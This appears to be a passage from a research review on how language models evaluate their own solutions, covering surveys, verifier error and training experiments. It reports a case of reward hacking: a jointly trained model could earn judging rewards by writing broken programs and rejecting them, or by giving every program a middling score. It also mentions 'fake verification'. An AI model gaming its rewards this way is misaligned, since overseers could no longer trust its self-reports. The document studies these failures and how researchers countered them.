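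Even then, self-evaluation was only partly neglected. Kadavath's group introduced P(True) in 2022, Xie's group put self-evaluation into beam search in 2023, and Valmeekam's group tested GPT-4 as a critic of its own plans the same year. In November 2024, Stroebl and colleagues showed how repeated sampling is limited when incorrect programs pass their tests. Part of their theory extended a model of imperfect judges that another group had published earlier that year.

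Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025) repeated the complaint in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, writing that the imperfections of verifiers "remain underexplored". They said that most theoretical work on sampling and selection assumed an accurate verifier, and named two recent exceptions, including the analysis of ROC curves by Dorner and colleagues. Their complaint covers unit tests and trained verifiers as well as self-evaluation.

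Papers from 2026 compare self-evaluation with training more directly. According to Singh and colleagues, reinforcement learning for reasoning focuses "almost exclusively" on producing correct solutions and treats verification as an afterthought or leaves it to something else. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* similarly describes improving generation as a long-standing central focus of the field.

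These statements deserve some caution because they come from papers that go on to fill the gap they describe, and authors have a reason to present their subject as neglected. None of the papers gives a count of studies.

### What the surveys can show

*Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) comes closest to providing a count. It lists 42 approaches to building verifiers for test-time scaling, which means spending more computation on answering a question without changing the model. By the dates it gives, one is from 2021, two are from 2023, 15 from 2024 and 24 from 2025, although the survey appeared in August 2025. The dates overstate the growth a little because some are dates of later publication. For example, the work on step values by Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues came out in 2024 but counts towards 2025.

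Only four of the 42 approaches are listed under self-verification, but that fraction is a poor estimate of how much of the research concerns self-evaluation. Several approaches under other headings also train a model to check its own work. More importantly, V and colleagues mostly left out methods that simply ask a model whether it is right, which is the kind of self-evaluation Zhang and colleagues studied.

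Broader surveys also don't show whether self-evaluation has been studied less than training. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) plots the cumulative number of reasoning papers from 2022 to February 2025, based on a keyword search. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) sorts papers by type of reasoning and follows each type over time. Someone could compare work on self-evaluation and training by classifying a random sample of such papers, though many would belong in both groups because they train a model to evaluate.

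Surveys also differ on where attention has moved. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* describes a shift from computation at the time of answering to training models to reason, with the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 as its example. In *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) see interest moving from larger models to better algorithms for answering, and they chart the "rapid growth" of tree search. Both can be right, since the first shift concerns how developers refine a model after its initial training and the second concerns its size. But growth in tree search doesn't necessarily mean growth in self-evaluation, because many of the systems that Wei and colleagues describe train a separate evaluator, while others reuse the generating model.

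By late 2026, some researchers were varying the evaluator's quality in experiments. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026), a November paper on generating programs, tests its method with seven verifiers. The weakest accepts every program. Three artificial ones reject about 25%, 50% and 75% of wrong programs, and the other three use a benchmark's public tests, its private tests or both. Work on self-evaluation itself had also grown, including Lu and colleagues' comparison of 37 models in 2025 and Singh and colleagues' tournaments in 2026.

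Evaluator error in general is therefore no longer understudied, but some narrower problems still seem to be. Few experiments have a current reasoning model judge its own unfinished chains, and even fewer separate random error from errors the evaluator shares with the generator.

### Reasons that researchers give

Training can use an almost exact signal. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts problems with known answers. A program gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* credits the success of DeepSeek-R1, which was trained this way, with inspiring a surge of research on generation. When a model searches for the answer to a new question, there is no answer key, so the search has to rely on noisier scores.

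This explains the appeal of training, but training and evaluation aren't clean opposites. Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, compare methods that learn from correctness rewards with methods that imitate worked solutions. Let H be the number of tokens a model may use on a problem and n the number of training examples. In the worst case, the shortfall in performance is proportional to

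H / √n for imitation, and at most H / n for a simple reward-based method.

If the number of examples grows in proportion to the token budget H, the shortfall from imitation grows as √H, while the shortfall from reward-based methods stays about constant. Quadrupling both tokens and examples would then double the shortfall from imitation. The result requires a model that already solves problems in varied ways and has a reasonable chance of beating its own average. Setlur and colleagues count both reinforcement learning and best-of-N search as reward-based methods. The success of reward-based training is therefore evidence that evaluation is valuable, but it provides little evidence of how well a model judges itself, because the evaluator is usually a program with an answer key.

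The gains from training also last. Wei and colleagues point out that a reward in reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters, while a reward in a search only guides one attempt at one problem. A search that writes 16 chains and judges each once makes 32 model calls for every question, however many questions it has answered before. *Entropy Centroids as Intrinsic Rewards for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes tree search as unsuitable for production use because of its cost and diminishing returns.

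Training and search differ less sharply in practice. Models trained to reason often write long chains, so they also use extra computation on every question. Developers can make the gains from search last by training a model on the best chains that a search finds. Search also avoids the damage that further training sometimes does to a model's other skills.

Majority voting gives researchers an easy way to avoid judging chains of thought in mathematics. Singh and colleagues say it suffices where answers are objective and easy to compare. Kong and colleagues' results on HMMT support this, since voting clearly beat choosing a single chain. V and colleagues note that current verifier benchmarks consist mainly of mathematics and code, so a large part of the field works on problems where voting is an option, although it doesn't help with most code.

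Unfinished chains are hard to study because they are hard to label. V and colleagues say that labelling steps by hand is infeasible at scale, and Wei and colleagues say that automatic methods are still limited to narrow domains such as mathematics. One method in V and colleagues' survey uses the formal tools Z3 and Isabelle to check individual steps, then trains a verifier on the results. A model can judge its own steps without labels, but researchers need labels to measure how often it is wrong.

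Low expectations may have discouraged research on self-evaluation as much as cost has. V and colleagues say they left out prompted self-evaluation because trained and symbolic verifiers have proved more robust and better calibrated. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* likewise notes that researchers have long considered language models incapable of verifying their own answers. Building better evaluators is sensible, but it leaves less known about the errors of prompted self-evaluation, which many people will keep using because it needs no training.

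### Reasons that are only inferences

Reasoning models may have drawn attention away from separate evaluation by doing some of it themselves. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, describe how developers moved from prompting models to reason towards training them to do it. Such a model can try an approach, check it and change course within one long chain, which leaves the researcher with one final answer to mark and no separate verdicts to examine. Hariri and colleagues don't argue that this reduced interest in self-evaluation, but they do point out the weakness of relying on one chain. If the model misinterprets the problem early on, it has to correct itself, because there is no competing chain to fall back on.

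When answers are known, researchers can also easily report coverage and leave out selection. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese technology company Meituan, uses pass@k to compare two ways of preparing a model to use tools, but the comparison doesn't address how to choose among the attempts. Hariri and colleagues recommend reporting the quality of the candidate pool separately from the accuracy of the whole system, which would make this omission visible. They also released 1,403,520 sampled attempts, so other researchers can test evaluators without generating their own chains. The focus on coverage may have led researchers to neglect self-evaluation, but this is a guess, because they rarely explain why they didn't study something.

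Small experiments may have hidden the problem as well. Iyengar proves a limit on the harm from wrong chains when a search picks at random among the chains an evaluator accepts. If f is the average share of wrong chains it accepts, then with N chains

loss in success rate ≤ N × f.

The loss is measured against an evaluator that accepts the same correct chains and no wrong ones. If an evaluator accepts 1% of wrong chains, searching over four chains loses at most four percentage points of accuracy, which a small test could easily miss. With 64 chains the limit is 64 points, which is too loose to rule out a large loss. This argument could explain why researchers overlook the errors of strict evaluators, such as good unit tests, but not those of a model that accepts most of its own wrong answers.

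In some fields, including formal proof with Lean, sound checkers remove the need for models to evaluate their own finished work. Wei and colleagues say that tree search works best when the final result can be reliably checked. They report typical gains of 10% to 40% over greedy decoding in mathematics and programming, but only marginal gains in open-ended writing. The most impressive results therefore tend to come from problems where the model doesn't have to make the final judgment. That may have made self-evaluation look less urgent than it is for problems without a reliable check.

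### Training a model to judge its own solutions

Better training could make separate evaluation unnecessary by teaching models to catch their mistakes as they write, but checking inside a chain is still self-evaluation and can fail in the same ways. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* cites analyses that found much of this checking to be "fake verification", in which the model appears to check its reasoning but the check has little effect on the answer.

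The paper tests whether learning to solve problems teaches a model to judge solutions, and vice versa. The researchers trained two versions of a Qwen2.5 model at each of three sizes, using the same mathematics problems and 1,000 steps for each version. They rewarded one version only for correct answers and the other only for correct verdicts on solutions it had just written. Each batch for the second version had equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, and the researchers dropped problems on which every attempt had failed.

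They then measured accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems. In a separate test, the models judged solutions written by a small DeepSeek reasoning model.

| Model size and training | Problems solved | Tokens per solution | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, to solve | 20.2% | 1,604 | 46.0% |
| 1.5 billion, to judge | 21.7% | 1,227 | 62.3% |
| 3 billion, to solve | 28.5% | 3,273 | 55.2% |
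| 3 billion, to judge | 29.5% | 1,936 | 65.7% |
| 7 billion, to solve | 38.9% | 4,458 | 68.8% |
| 7 billion, to judge | 38.4% | 1,152 | 69.5% |

Models trained only to judge solved about as many problems on average as those trained only to solve, and they wrote much shorter solutions. Results varied by benchmark. The largest model solved 18.1% of AIME 2025 problems after training to solve and 11.7% after training to judge, but on MATH-500 it solved 70.9% after training to solve and 74.7% after training to judge.

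The paper concludes that learning to solve doesn't improve self-verification, and the results for the two smaller models support this. Before training, they judged the DeepSeek solutions correctly 45.6% and 59.8% of the time. Learning to solve barely changed the first model's accuracy and lowered the second's. But the largest model started at 64.5% and gained 4.4 points from learning to solve, nearly as much as the 5.0 points it gained from learning to judge. The asymmetry may therefore be weaker in larger models, but the researchers tested none above 7 billion parameters.

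Better judgment helped less with selection. The researchers sampled 32 solutions per problem from the smallest model and compared an ordinary majority vote with one that also used the model's verdicts. Each cell shows accuracy without the verdicts, then with them.

| Training | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | Minerva |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3%, 3.3% | 52.2%, 52.4% | 22.4%, 22.3% | 14.3%, 10.7% |
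| To solve | 0%, 0% | 54.2%, 53.0% | 23.4%, 23.6% | 15.8%, 13.6% |
| To judge | 3.3%, 6.7% | 55.2%, 56.4% | 25.8%, 27.2% | 16.2%, 16.2% |

Only the model trained to judge gained consistently from its verdicts, and the gains were small. It solved one more problem out of 30 on AIME and six more out of 500 on MATH-500. For the other two versions, using the verdicts lowered scores on Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions. Training to solve had raised the voting score on MATH-500 by only two points, so matching that training is a less demanding test than it sounds.

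A further experiment tested whether models catch mistakes within a chain of thought. GPT-4.1 rewrote solutions to 1,545 problems as unfinished chains containing mistakes, and each model was then asked to continue them. The model trained to judge reached the right answer more often than the untrained model or the one trained to solve. This is good evidence that the skill carries over from giving separate verdicts to checking reasoning in progress. However, the mistakes came from another model, so the test is weaker evidence about errors a model makes for reasons it can't detect.

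Alternating between training to solve and training to judge worked slightly better than either alone in most cases. It raised the smallest model's average accuracy from 20.2% to 22.7% and the largest model's from 38.9% to 40.3%. The middle model reached 29.4%, about the same as with training only to judge.

### Training to solve and compare at the same time

Singh and colleagues trained one model to write programs and to compare pairs of them. They started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct and used 24,000 programming problems with tests. In each comparison, the model gave both programs a score, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 1. If v is the score and y is 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one, the reward for judging is

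½ × the sum of (1 − |v − y|) over the two programs, counting only scores with |v − y| ≤ 0.2.

A model earns 0.9 if it gives a correct program 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1, but it earns nothing if it gives both 0.5. Without the cutoff, giving both 0.5 would earn 0.5 every time, and the model trained that way learned to give every program a safe middling score.

A second failure came from using one model to both write and judge programs. When both programs in a pair could be wrong, the model could earn judging rewards by writing empty or obviously broken programs and then correctly rejecting them. Singh and colleagues prevented this by using only pairs with at least one correct program. A model can therefore raise its self-evaluation score without becoming a better model, by making its own mistakes easier to spot.

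The comparison with ordinary training was fair in computation, since the ordinary version wrote eight programs per problem during training, while the joint version wrote four and made four judgments. With one attempt per problem, the joint version scored higher by 2.9 points on the older LiveCodeBench set, 2.7 on the newer one and 8.7 on CodeContests.

Singh and colleagues also had both versions write 16 programs and choose one by pairwise comparison. On the older LiveCodeBench set, the joint version then led by 3.6 points, barely more than with one attempt. Most of its advantage on that test therefore came from writing better programs, with little sign of better selection. A comparison on CodeContests gave a similar result. After selection, the joint version beat a model trained to score programs one at a time by 7.3 points, but it already led by about six points with a single attempt.

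The verdicts also worked better when the model trained on programs it had just written. When Singh and colleagues instead used programs the model had written before training began, results were worse on all three tests. A model's mistakes change as it improves, so practice on old mistakes prepares it less well for judging new ones.

### Self-checking in a large model

LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601, with 560 billion parameters, is far larger than the models in these experiments. Meituan, its developer, reports that even advanced reasoning models often struggle to judge their own solutions when they have no answer to compare them with. Meituan added a self-verification phase that starts when the model's progress in solving problems stalls. The phase emphasises hard cases and ties the influence of the verdicts to the quality of the solutions, to discourage shortcuts.

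Meituan says that this sped up training and improved generation, but gives no figures for these effects or for the accuracy of the verdicts. It also says that judging is easier than solving and usually earns higher rewards. That can be consistent with the finding that models judge poorly, because guessing "correct" or "incorrect" at random is right about half the time, while a random answer to a hard problem is almost always wrong.

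Training did not remove the need to deal with competing chains. For difficult questions, LongCat has a mode that writes several chains in parallel and passes their answers to a summary model, which compares them and writes the final response. Meituan added another stage of reinforcement learning to improve the summary step. The summary model can combine answers as well as choose between them, but it can still select a wrong answer or leave out a correct one.

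A smaller experiment suggests that self-checking can make extra attempts more useful even when the model doesn't choose the final answer. *Eliciting Self-Verification in Multimodal Reasoning Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model that answers questions about images with the help of text searches. On 256 questions, it kept improving with up to 15 parallel searches, while a comparison model stopped improving after about five. A majority vote chose the final answer for both. The paper attributes the difference to more varied searches and better filtering of evidence, which would produce better candidate answers.
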